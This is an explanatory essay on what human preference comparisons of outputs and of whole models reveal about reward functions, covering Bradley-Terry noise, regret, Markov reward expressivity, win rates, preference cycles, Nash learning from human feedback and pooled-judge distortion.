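A judge who makes mistakes reveals more than one who makes none. An error-free judge would prefer A to B and B to C every time, so her choices would not show which gap was larger. The noisy judge's rates of 73% and 90% show which is larger, because she errs less often when the gap is wide. Skalse and colleagues describe the difference as one between *ordinal* information, which gives only an order, and *cardinal* information, which also gives sizes.

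The result that a judge's mistakes can reveal the size of the gap between two responses relies on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. The analyst needs the precise probability that the judge prefers one response to the other, which takes many verdicts on the same pair. The mistakes must also depend on the gap in the assumed way. A judge who clicks on the wrong response one time in ten, however far apart the responses are, reveals only their order.

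A ranking is enough to pick the best of three responses, but not to choose between actions with uncertain results. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with three outcomes. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky action is equally likely to win or lose, and a loss earns −10. If a win earns 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is the better choice. If a win earns 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, a judge who compares outcomes without error prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, so the agent can't learn from her comparisons which action to take.

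A noisy judge's verdicts can in principle show the size of the gap between two outputs. Taken at face value, a gap of 9 means that she wrongly prefers safety to winning about once in 8,100 comparisons, and a gap of 11 means about once in 60,000. Telling these apart would take tens of thousands of verdicts on one pair. If she were ten times noisier, she would correctly prefer winning 71% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second, and roughly a thousand verdicts would be enough. Verdicts therefore show the size of a gap best when the judge finds the choice fairly hard.

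An analyst who doesn't know the form of the noise can get the action wrong even with exact probabilities. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove this with a judge who prefers a good outcome to a middling one 70% of the time, the middling one to a bad one 80% of the time, and the good one to the bad one 90.3% of the time. The Bradley-Terry curve fits all three figures if the lower gap is 1.64 times the upper one. A slightly different curve also fits all three, but with a lower gap only 1.5 times the upper one. Now offer an agent the middling outcome for certain, or a gamble with a 61% chance of the good outcome and a 39% chance of the bad one. The gamble is worth taking only if the ratio is below about 1.56, so the two curves recommend different actions. (The paper prints the two chances the wrong way round, and with those numbers both curves favour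 the certain outcome.)

This also assumes that a difference that is easier to see is worth a greater risk. A judge might easily see that one response is better than another and still not care very much. One could test the assumption by asking her to choose between the gamble and the certain outcome. She would then be comparing *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, which is closer to comparing models than to comparing outputs.

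### Problems with short clips

A ranking can also give too little information when nothing is random. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, simplified here, an agent can leave at once with a penalty of 3 or take a two-step detour. If each detour step carries a penalty of 1, the detour is better, and if each carries a penalty of 2, leaving at once is better. An error-free judge who sees one step at a time prefers a detour step to the exit in both cases, so her judgments don't show which route is better.

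Even when the judge is noisy, comparisons of clips of the same length, which are the usual kind, can't detect a constant added to the reward for every step. If someone adds 2 points per step, both clips in each pair gain the same amount, so no verdict changes. But an agent that lost 1 point per step until it reached its goal would now gain 1 point per step, and its best policy would be to stay away from the goal forever. Knox and colleagues found that, without a fix for this, learning from totals did catastrophically badly on tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. They suggest the problem may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often make every run last equally long. Skalse and colleagues' result for noisy comparisons avoids the problem because it allows clips of different lengths.

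With language models, a whole response usually counts as a single step. Comparisons of single steps don't reveal the discount, which is how much weight to give a good answer now against trouble later in the conversation.

### What the judge has in mind

All these results assume that the judge adds up the rewards within a clip and ignores everything outside it. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this. They describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and the clip ends just before a terrible crash. In the other, the car starts on course for the crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, since nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

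Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far it departs from the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(\text{total reward in the clip} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the return the agent would collect from situation $s$ onward if it acted as well as possible. Suppose the crash has a reward of −100 and the scrape has a reward of −5. The first car starts with a value of 0 and ends with a value of −100, so its regret is 100. The second car could do no better than a scrape from where it started, so its regret is 0. The judge compares regrets instead of totals, and the usual formula turns the difference into a probability.

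On this account, a person judging a two-second clip of driving relies partly on a belief about a whole policy. She has in mind the best policy she can imagine, rather than the one that produced the clip. An algorithm that assumes she compared the total reward within each clip will credit the steps in the clip with value that she expected to come afterward.

The two accounts agree when two trajectories start in the same situation, run to the end, and involve no chance, because the difference in regret is then the difference in total reward. Two complete answers to one question fit this description, though less well when the user will reply, because the judge may prefer the answer that sets up a better conversation.

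To test the idea, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a van drives across a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. Each person then played the game and compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

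Regret predicted people's choices modestly better than totals did. The average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for totals and 0.69 for guessing. These losses are roughly equivalent to giving the choices people made probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. A second test supports the result. Among pairs with the same difference in totals, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

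Training also worked better with the regret account. With small sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, it led to a nearly perfect policy more often. With larger sets, both accounts always did, though regret usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected extra comparisons to help the method based on totals, because it had done worse than random driving without them. Still, this was one simple game, and the players had been told what everything was worth. The study shows that people look beyond the clip when they know the rules, but it didn't test how well they do so when judging code or medical advice.

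If people judge clips by regret, the order of their preferences is enough to find the best policy. Knox and colleagues prove this for unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, with or without noise. It works because clips with zero regret rank highest, contain only best actions, and together include a best action for every situation. When chance is involved, regret depends on the decision, not its outcome. In the gamble above, if a win earns 11, the judge prefers the risky action to the safe one even in a clip where the gamble loses.

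This works because the judge already knows which action is best, but in a hard task she may not. She must also ignore luck, and it's uncertain whether people would. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the screen can influence which they judge. The van game couldn't settle this because nothing in it was random. Knox and colleagues' proof also covers only the best policies, so it gives no guarantee when someone must choose between two flawed ones.

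### What the verdicts leave out

A reward function may score a dangerous dose of medicine 6 points below a correct one. The score is the same whether a model recommends that dose once in ten requests or once in a million. A model's average reward for request $x$ is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$. Comparisons supply only $r$. To learn about $\pi$, someone has to draw responses from the model and score them, which is cheap once there is a reward function to do the scoring.

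The scores are also unreliable for kinds of output that the judge has hardly seen. Suppose two kinds of response appear in thousands of comparisons and a third appears in only one, which it happens to win. The usual fitting method then gives the third kind a very high score, and a policy trained to maximise the score produces only that kind. More comparisons of the first two kinds don't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some cases the policy falls short of the best one by at least a fixed amount on average, however much data there is. They also show that a method that lowers the scores of poorly represented responses can get close to the best policy if the data cover enough of the right responses. Skalse and colleagues' guarantees have the same limit, because the data don't determine the reward for a step that was unreachable during collection, which is a problem if the agent later works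 somewhere the step is possible.

A single score also doesn't show the reasons for a preference. A judge may care about both speed and safety in a self-driving car and find that neither of two trips is better overall. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that judges couldn't compare, whereas Drago and colleagues treat "incomparable" as a separate answer that shows where the judge's goals conflict. Even so, under their formula the answers identify the sum of the goals but not each goal. With two goals, an analyst can't tell which is speed and which is safety, or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of goals fit the same answers.

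A judge comparing two outputs has no reason to penalize flaws in a model's overall distribution of outputs, such as a lack of variety. The reward function misses these flaws too, because it scores one output at a time. Suppose a judge finds two stories equally good and the reward function scores them equally. A model that always writes the first, a model that always writes the second, and a model that picks between them at random all earn the same average reward, even though the judge may strongly prefer the third model.

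## What do comparisons of whole models reveal?

A comparison of two whole models can show how a person weighs a rare disaster against many small improvements. It can also show that she wants something no single output has, such as variety. But it doesn't show which part of a model's behaviour decided her preference, so a developer who learns only that she prefers model B to model A still doesn't know what to fix in A.

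### A judge who cares only about average reward

Suppose first that the judge wants only the highest average reward. In a given environment, an agent's policy determines how likely each trajectory is, just as a lottery's rules determine how likely each prize is. She prefers the policy with the higher expected return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons of such lotteries reveal the reward function except for its scale, shaping that shifts the returns from all starting states equally, and the rewards for steps the agent can never reach. A noisy judge's comparisons of complete trajectories reveal just as much if her noise level is unknown. But if the judge makes no errors, comparisons of single trajectories may reveal only their order, while comparisons of lotteries still reveal the relative sizes of rewards.

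Lotteries reveal more because of a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If someone's choices between lotteries follow certain rules, we can assign each prize a number, its *utility*, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The choices determine these numbers except for the zero point and the unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ only in their zero point and unit, so they give different numbers but agree on whether today's rise was twice as large as yesterday's.

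Comparisons of outcomes could not show whether the risky action in the earlier example was worth taking. A judge who compares a policy that always takes the risk with one that always plays safe shows in one verdict which action is better.

### The standard gamble

The *standard gamble* turns such verdicts into numbers. Suppose a medical assistant can respond to a question about a dose in three ways: it gives the correct dose, it declines to answer, or it gives a dangerous dose. Let the correct dose be worth 1 and the dangerous dose 0. To find out what declining is worth, the analyst offers the judge a choice between a model that always declines and a model that gives the correct dose with probability $p$ and the dangerous dose otherwise. The second model has an average value of

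$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p$$

so if she prefers the model that declines, declining is worth more than $p$. The analyst then tries the middle of the remaining range:

| Chance of the correct dose | Model she prefers | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The one that declines | 0.5 to 1 |
| 75% | The one that declines | 0.75 to 1 |
| 87.5% | The one that declines | 0.875 to 1 |
| 93.75% | The one that declines | 0.9375 to 1 |
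| 96.875% | The gamble | 0.9375 to 0.96875 |

Each verdict halves the range, so after $n$ verdicts the analyst knows the value to within $1/2^n$. Five verdicts narrow the range to 1/32, and ten narrow it to less than 0.001. In this example, the step from declining to a dangerous dose is between 15 and 31 times as bad as the step from a correct dose to declining.

The search assumes that some chance $p$ makes the two models equally good. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) discusses this assumption, which is usually called *continuity*. A judge who refuses any risk of a dangerous dose violates it. In every comparison, she would choose the model that declines, so the estimate of $p$ would approach 1. That would imply that declining is as good as giving the correct dose, even though she thinks the correct dose is better.

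The judge also has to know $p$. A sample of responses can easily miss a rare fault, so somebody has to tell her the rate, and she then has to reason well about a small probability. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the extensive psychological research by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others showing that people depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules, but reply that people's goals may be rational even if their behaviour isn't. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the analyst, who can observe only the judge's behaviour.

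### Policies can't form every lottery

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers all lotteries over trajectories, but policies can produce only some of them. For example, an agent can choose whether to toss a coin but not how it lands. If heads gives a reward of 10 and tails gives nothing, the toss adds 5 on average to the return of every policy that includes it, so comparing policies can't distinguish this coin from one that gives 5 either way. Skalse and colleagues leave the question of how much an ordering of policies reveals to future work.

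Comparing whole chatbots doesn't determine the unknown constant for each request, because both models answer the same requests. But it does put gains on different requests on one scale. Suppose half of all requests are tax questions, which A answers better, and half are for poems, which B writes better. If the judge prefers A, its lead on tax matters more to her than B's lead on poems. Even error-free comparisons of single outputs couldn't show this, because each covers only one request. Similarly, someone who keeps assistant B because A deleted her files shows that A's ten blunders matter more to her than its ninety slightly clearer answers.

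### Tasks that no step-by-step reward fits

So far, we have assumed that the judge wants a high total of some reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* whether everything a person might want from an agent can be expressed this way. They considered *Markov* reward functions, in which the reward for a step depends on that step and not on earlier ones.

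"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" lets a person describe a task in any of three ways. She can name a *set of acceptable policies*, which the reward function must make equally good and better than every other policy. She can give an *ordering of policies*, with as many ranks as she likes and some pairs left unranked. Or she can give an *ordering of trajectories* of a fixed length, for example by ranking those that reach the goal safely in under 30 steps above the rest. Orderings let her distinguish between failures. An agent that walks into a fire and an agent that never moves both fail to reach the goal, but most people would consider the first worse.

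Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of description there are tasks that no Markov reward function fits. In a simplified version of their main example, an agent passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its task is to press each button exactly once, in either order. Let the rewards for red and blue be $r_1$ and $b_1$ in the first room, and $r_2$ and $b_2$ in the second. Then

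$$\underbrace{(r_1 + b_2) + (b_1 + r_2)}_{\text{the two correct sequences}} = \underbrace{(r_1 + r_2) + (b_1 + b_2)}_{\text{the two wrong sequences}}$$

The two correct sequences together earn the same total reward as the two wrong ones, so they can't both earn more than both wrong ones. If the correct sequences tie for the highest reward, the wrong ones tie with them. Discounting doesn't change this, since it only shrinks the rewards in the second room.

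In another example, the only acceptable policy would take a particular action in a situation it never reaches. A policy that differs only in that action behaves identically in practice, so every reward function gives the two policies the same value.

More tasks can be expressed under a looser standard, which only requires acceptable sequences to score higher than unacceptable ones. Suppose the agent must press red at least once, which rules out only blue-blue. No reward function gives the three acceptable sequences equal totals and blue-blue a lower one. But a reward of 1 for each red press gives red-red a total of 2, red-blue and blue-red 1 each, and blue-blue 0, which meets the looser standard.

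To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four situations and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each variation of the environment or task, using an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. In nearly every variation, some sets had no suitable reward function. More tasks could be expressed under the looser standard, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

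The experiment shows that the button task is not a rare exception, but it doesn't show how often a reward fails to express what people actually want. Four situations and three actions allow 81 policies that always take the same action in the same situation, and a few of these picked at random have no common purpose. People usually choose acceptable policies for a reason, and a reward may be able to express that reason. A separate result matters more in practice. A task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both, so a designer needs to know where the agent will work.

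### A reply from the axioms

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out what a person's preferences must be like for this to be true. They start with preferences over lotteries, where the prizes are histories of what the agent observed and did, and list five axioms:

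| Axiom | What it means for the judge |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | If A is at least as good as B, this stays true when she mixes each with the same chance of C. |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. |
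| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before A and B multiplies the gap between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step. |

They prove that a Markov reward function fits her preferences if and only if all five axioms hold. (The discount may vary from step to step.)

The button task violates temporal indifference. After a red press the judge wants blue next, and after a blue press she wants red. The first press reverses her preference about the second, whereas the axiom would only allow it to shrink the gap between the two colors. This can be fixed by including a record of the first button in the agent's situation, so that the reward in the second room can depend on it. The example with the unreachable situation violates a more basic assumption, that a judge who cares about what happens has no reason to prefer one of two policies that lead to identical histories.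 If she worries that the situation might arise, she should include that possibility in the environment.

This reply removes much of the difficulty. The first four axioms are enough for a reward that may depend on the whole history, although computing it could require a perfect memory. An agent can also learn the button task from comparisons of outputs, as long as the judge sees complete trajectories and the reward function scores each one as a whole, because a single trajectory shows whether the agent pressed both buttons.

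The remaining preferences are about the lottery itself. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a judge who wants a certain trajectory to happen with at least some minimum probability and doesn't care how far the probability exceeds it. Suppose a games company wants its computer opponent to lose at least half of its games and doesn't care how many more it loses. If a loss scores $v$ and a win scores 0, opponents that lose never, half the time and always have average scores of 0, $v/2$ and $v$. The company prefers the second opponent to the first, so $v$ must be positive. But then the third scores higher than the second, although the company is indifferent between them. No way of scoring single games can represent the company's preferences, even if the score depends on the game's whole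 history.

Limits on errors cause the same problem. Suppose a hospital wants the clearest answers it can get with at most one serious error per 1,000 requests. Model A makes no serious errors. Model B is clearer but makes two per 1,000, so the hospital chooses A. Now suppose the hospital sends a random half of its requests to a third model that makes no serious errors. The combination with B makes one serious error per 1,000 requests, which is within the limit, and is clearer than the combination with A. The hospital now prefers B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such goals don't always fit their account.

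The hospital's preference can be reasonable because the rate of errors can matter in itself. For instance, if doctors stop trusting an assistant once its error rate passes a certain level, the error that takes it past that level does more damage than the first. If every error did the same harm, one could argue that the hospital should weigh errors against clarity at a constant rate. Subramani and colleagues, who compared 17 ways of specifying what an agent should do, concede that if preferences ought to satisfy independence and continuity, it's doubtful how much one gains from methods that can express more than scores for trajectories.

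### When no output is better but one model is

*Distributional properties* are the clearest example of what comparing whole models can reveal and comparing single outputs can't. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model whose task is to pick a digit from 0 to 9 uniformly at random. Nobody has a reason to prefer 3 to 7, so an honest judge calls every pair of digits a tie. But a judge comparing whole models can prefer one that picks all ten digits equally often to one that always answers 7, because only the first does the task.

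Average scores can't separate these two models, just as they couldn't separate the models that wrote equally good stories. A measure that can has to depend on the probabilities themselves. One such measure is *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log_2 \pi(y)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of digit $y$. Entropy is 0 for the model that always answers 7, 1 for a model that answers 3 or 7 with equal probability, and 3.32 for the uniform model.

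A judge who values variety also violates independence. If she considers the models "always 3" and "always 7" equally bad, independence requires her to remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with "always 7". But she prefers the first mixture, because it answers 3 or 7 while the second still answers only 7.

In the other example from Wang and colleagues, an image generator receives the prompt "a software engineer". A picture of a woman answers the prompt as well as a picture of a man. But a judge who sees a group of pictures, nearly all of men, may well prefer another group with a more even mix of gender and race. Unlike in the digits example, the prompt doesn't determine the right mix. One judge may want equal numbers of men and women, and another may want the proportions found in the profession. These judges can choose different models even if they agree that no single picture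 is better than any other.

Treating a whole batch of outputs as one output avoids the problem in principle. A score for ten pictures together can reward variety, just as a score for a whole trajectory can reward pressing both buttons. But small batches reveal only large faults. Ten draws from a uniform model contain six or seven different digits on average, so repeats don't prove a fault. A model that answers 7 twice as often as it should would produce two 7s on average instead of one, which a judge could easily attribute to chance.

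### One bit per verdict

A verdict with two possible answers carries at most one *bit* of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It carries less when one answer is more likely than the other. If the analyst is already 90% sure that the judge will choose A, the verdict carries 0.47 bits on average.

A comparison of outputs also yields at most one bit, but that bit concerns two texts the analyst can read, while a verdict on models concerns everything the models did. Verdicts on models are also slow to obtain. Suppose the analyst wants to place each of a reward function's 100 unknown weights at one of 100 levels. This takes at least 665 verdicts, because $n$ verdicts can distinguish at most $2^n$ possibilities. If the judge tries two assistants for two weeks each before every verdict, she will need about 50 years.

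Model comparisons are much better suited to choosing from a short list. With an error-free judge, picking the best of $N$ models takes $N-1$ verdicts, since every model except the winner has to lose once. The company then knows which model to use, but it has learned nothing about what was wrong with the others.

Comparisons of whole models can locate a fault if the developer can build new models to compare. Suppose a new version of an assistant differs from the old one by 1,024 changes to the training data, and exactly one of them made it worse. Comparing only these two versions, however many times, will not identify the harmful change. But the developer can build a hybrid with half of the changes and ask the judge to compare it with the old version. The harmful change is in that half if the hybrid is worse, and in the other half if it is just as good. Repeating this on the remaining changes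 finds the harmful one in ten verdicts, because each verdict rules out half of them. Picking the best of 1,024 unrelated models would take 1,023 verdicts, because each verdict rules out only one model.

Each of those ten verdicts requires the developer to train a new model and the judge to test it for long enough to notice the fault. The search can also go wrong if several changes are harmful, or if one change hides the effect of another.

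Comparing single outputs often locates a fault more directly than comparing whole models. If the new version makes a serious mistake on one request in 100, a judge who reads 300 pairs of responses has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. She then knows which request led to the mistake and what the model wrote, but not which change to the training data caused it. This doesn't work for a distributional fault, because no single pair of responses contains it.

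A developer can also ask the person comparing whole models to explain her choice. An explanation such as "It deleted my files" provides far more information than the one bit in the choice itself, and the developer immediately knows where to look. But she can only mention what she noticed. Staff who find an assistant tiresome may not realise that this is because it begins every answer the same way.

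## When do verdicts on outputs add up to a verdict on the model?

Verdicts on outputs add up to a verdict on the model if the judge values a model at the average value of its outputs, if the test inputs match those the model will meet in use, and if the verdicts preserve how much better one output is than another. The difference in value between models A and B is then the average difference in reward:

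$$V(A) - V(B) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar r_A(x) - \bar r_B(x)\big]$$

A judge who wants variety, or who sets a limit on the rate of serious errors, doesn't judge a model by the average value of its outputs, so adding up her verdicts on single outputs can't represent her choice between models. This can also fail for a judge who cares only about averages.

Researchers often report a *win rate* instead of an average reward. This is the probability that a judge prefers A's output to B's on a randomly drawn input:

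$$W(A,B) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim A,\;y'\sim B}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Win rate and average reward always agree on which model is better if the probability of preferring an output rises linearly with its lead in reward, because averaging the probabilities then amounts to averaging the rewards. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that the two measures also agree when every output is either right or wrong. If A solves 80% of maths problems and B solves 70%, and a tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 55%, which is 50% plus half of its ten-point lead. The Bradley-Terry curve is nearly straight for small differences in reward but flattens for large ones.

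### Ninety small gains and ten disasters

In the earlier example of two assistants, A is slightly clearer on ninety requests and makes a serious mistake on the other ten. Suppose A's response is 1 point better on each of the ninety and 20 points worse on each of the ten.

| Measure | Result | Better assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A's win rate with an error-free judge | 90% | A |
| A's win rate with a Bradley-Terry judge | 66% | A |
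| A's average lead in reward per request | −1.1 | B |

Suppose model A's response scores 1 point higher than model B's on ninety requests and 20 points lower on ten others. A Bradley-Terry judge prefers A's response 73% of the time on the ninety requests and almost never on the ten, so A is expected to win about 66 of the 100 comparisons. But A's average lead is $(90 \times 1 - 10 \times 20)/100 = -1.1$, which means B scores higher on average.

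The win rate barely reflects how bad the mistakes are. If each mistake lost A 5 points instead of 20, A would be the better assistant by 0.4 points per request, but its win rate would rise only from 65.8% to 65.9%. Once a judge is almost certain to reject a response, making the response worse barely lowers the win rate.

A reward function fitted correctly to the same judge's verdicts gives the right answer, which is that A is worse on average. It converts her choices on each request into a difference in reward, +1 on ninety requests and −20 on ten, and then averages these differences, which puts A behind by 1.1. A leaderboard that fits one Bradley-Terry score to each model pools the verdicts first and then converts the total, which puts A ahead by $\ln(0.658/0.342) = 0.65$.

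Estimating the −20 from real data is hard, because a Bradley-Terry judge would prefer the response with the serious mistake only about once in 485 million comparisons. Sriraman and Block note that the number of comparisons needed to fit Bradley-Terry rewards grows exponentially with the largest reward. It helps to add responses of intermediate quality. If the judge also compares responses 4 points apart, she prefers the worse one about 1.8% of the time, which is often enough to measure, and five such steps add up to 20. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, since B is the better choice whenever a mistake lowers the reward by more than 9 points.

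Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that average reward and win rate can disagree even when no response is disastrous. Suppose three responses to one request have rewards of 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. One model gives the worst response two-thirds of the time and the best one otherwise, for an average reward of 0.73. A second model always gives the middle response, for an average of 0.69, but wins 50.5% of comparisons against the first. The conflict matters when a developer has to choose between two imperfect models. It would disappear if the developer could build any model, because one that always gives the best response is best on both measures.

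### Test requests that differ from real ones

Even a perfect reward function can lead to the wrong choice of model if the test requests differ from those the model will receive in use. With the margins above, A is better on average as long as it makes serious mistakes on fewer than one request in 21, or 4.8%. If it makes them on 2% of requests in a test set, A leads by an average of 0.58 points. In a hospital where it makes them on 10% of requests, choosing A would lower the average score by 1.1 points.

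Different models are often good at different things. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) compared language models on several categories of prompt, using reward functions in place of judges, and no model dominated in every category. The overall winner therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind the test contains. An analyst who recorded the categories can correct for the test's mix afterwards by weighting each category by its share of real use, provided the test included every category that matters.

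### Three models in a circle

Win rates may not even put models in order. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three models produce outputs whose quality we can write as a number, and each model produces its three kinds of output equally often:

| Model | Quality of its outputs | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | Model 2, with probability 5/9 |
| 2 | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | Model 3, with probability 5/9 |
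| 3 | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | Model 1, with probability 5/9 |

Model 1's best output beats everything from model 2, and its other two beat only model 2's worst, so model 1 wins five of the nine equally likely pairs. The judge is consistent, since she always prefers the higher number. The circle appears because counting wins ignores the margins. It remains even if she errs as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, with these numbers as rewards, in which case the three win rates become 50.3%, 53.0% and 53.0%.

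The ranking therefore depends on the choice of opponent. If a benchmark compares every model with model 2, model 1 looks better than model 3. If it compares them with model 1 instead, model 3 looks better than model 2.

A company that releases a new model whenever it beats the current one can even lower its average output quality with every release. Suppose it starts with model 3 and then releases three models in turn, with outputs of quality 1, 5.5 and 7.5; 1.5, 4 and 8; and 2, 4.5 and 5. Each new model beats the one before it with probability 5/9, but average quality falls from 5 to 4.67, then 4.5, then 3.83.

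Munos and colleagues respond to such circles by looking for a model that no other model beats more than half the time. They define the preference for one model over another as the expected preference between their outputs, which is the win rate defined above. Their method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, treats training as a game in which two players each choose a model and try to win as many comparisons as possible. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own. If the players could choose only among the three models above, the solution would be to use each model a third of the time. This mixture wins exactly half of its comparisons against any of the three.

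Later methods, including *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), start from the same definition. The 2026 paper applies it to diffusion models, a common type of image generator. As with leaderboards, people or a model trained to stand in for them compare only outputs, and the algorithm averages their verdicts. Like average reward, this average can't distinguish a model that always answers 7 from one that picks digits at random.

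### Judges who want different things

The same circle can arise from disagreement between people. Munos and colleagues reuse the nine numbers as three people's scores for three responses. The first person scores the responses 2, 1 and 3, the second scores them 4, 6 and 5, and the third scores them 9, 8 and 7. Each person has a clear ranking, but two of the three people prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first.

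Pooled verdicts can also clearly favor an output that is bad for a minority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 point because the information clutters the answer, while the other 20% gain 10 points because they learn how to pay for college. Mentioning the grant gains $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points on average. But 80% of the verdicts go against it, so a reward function fitted to them scores the answer that omits the grant higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$.

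This resembles the arithmetic for the two assistants, with people in place of requests. But while an analyst knows which request each verdict was about, and so can work out the margin on each request before averaging, she usually doesn't know which kind of person gave the verdict. An 80% preference could mean that everyone leans the same way and sometimes errs, or that four people in five are certain and the fifth is equally certain of the opposite. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, note that one can read such a figure as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the response, or as one person's degree of belief that she prefers it. They argue for the second reading, but pooled data alone can't distinguish between them.

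Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a verdict but isn't an input to the reward function *hidden context*. Besides the judge's identity, it includes her mood and the instructions she received. They prove that when people compare every pair of responses equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores put the responses in the order of their *Borda counts*. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses, and the name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way. Here is an invented example with three responses and two groups of error-free judges:

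| Response | Value to 60% of judges | Value to 40% of judges | Average value | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of judges prefer it to each of the others. But B gets the highest score, because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer removes C, which nobody ranks first, from the comparisons, A comes first. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fit the pooled preferences exactly, the fitted scores can also change with how often people see each response.

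Leaderboards pool people's verdicts in the same way. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, combines the verdicts of users with different tastes and tasks into one Bradley-Terry score per model. This effectively ranks the models by Borda count. The table above applies equally if A, B and C are chatbots.

Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank responses by average value if the differences between people act like random noise of the same kind on every response. This condition is plausible if people differ in how carefully they read. It fails in the Pell Grant example because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of answer and is much stronger on one side. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from pooled comparisons, even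 with unlimited data.

### How much pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, which is the highest average value that any model could have given users, divided by the average value that the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and at 2 users get half of what was possible. They assume that every response is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that each user follows the Bradley-Terry formula with differences in value multiplied by a number $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. If each user gives only one comparison, then in the worst case no method can guarantee a distortion below

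$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a user prefers a perfect response to a worthless one 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. With $\beta = 5$, those figures rise to 99.3% and 2.53. More reliable users make the worst case worse because their verdicts carry less information about how strongly they prefer one response to another. The bend in the curve is again the cause, because the pooled verdicts would give the average lead in value directly if the chance of choosing a response rose in a straight line with its lead.

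Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning reaches this limit as the data grow. Standard training from human feedback can do about twice as badly when $\beta$ is large. Developers usually limit how far training may move a model from its original behaviour. Under that restriction, the worst case for standard training grows exponentially with $\beta$, or is even unbounded if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much ordinary users lose.

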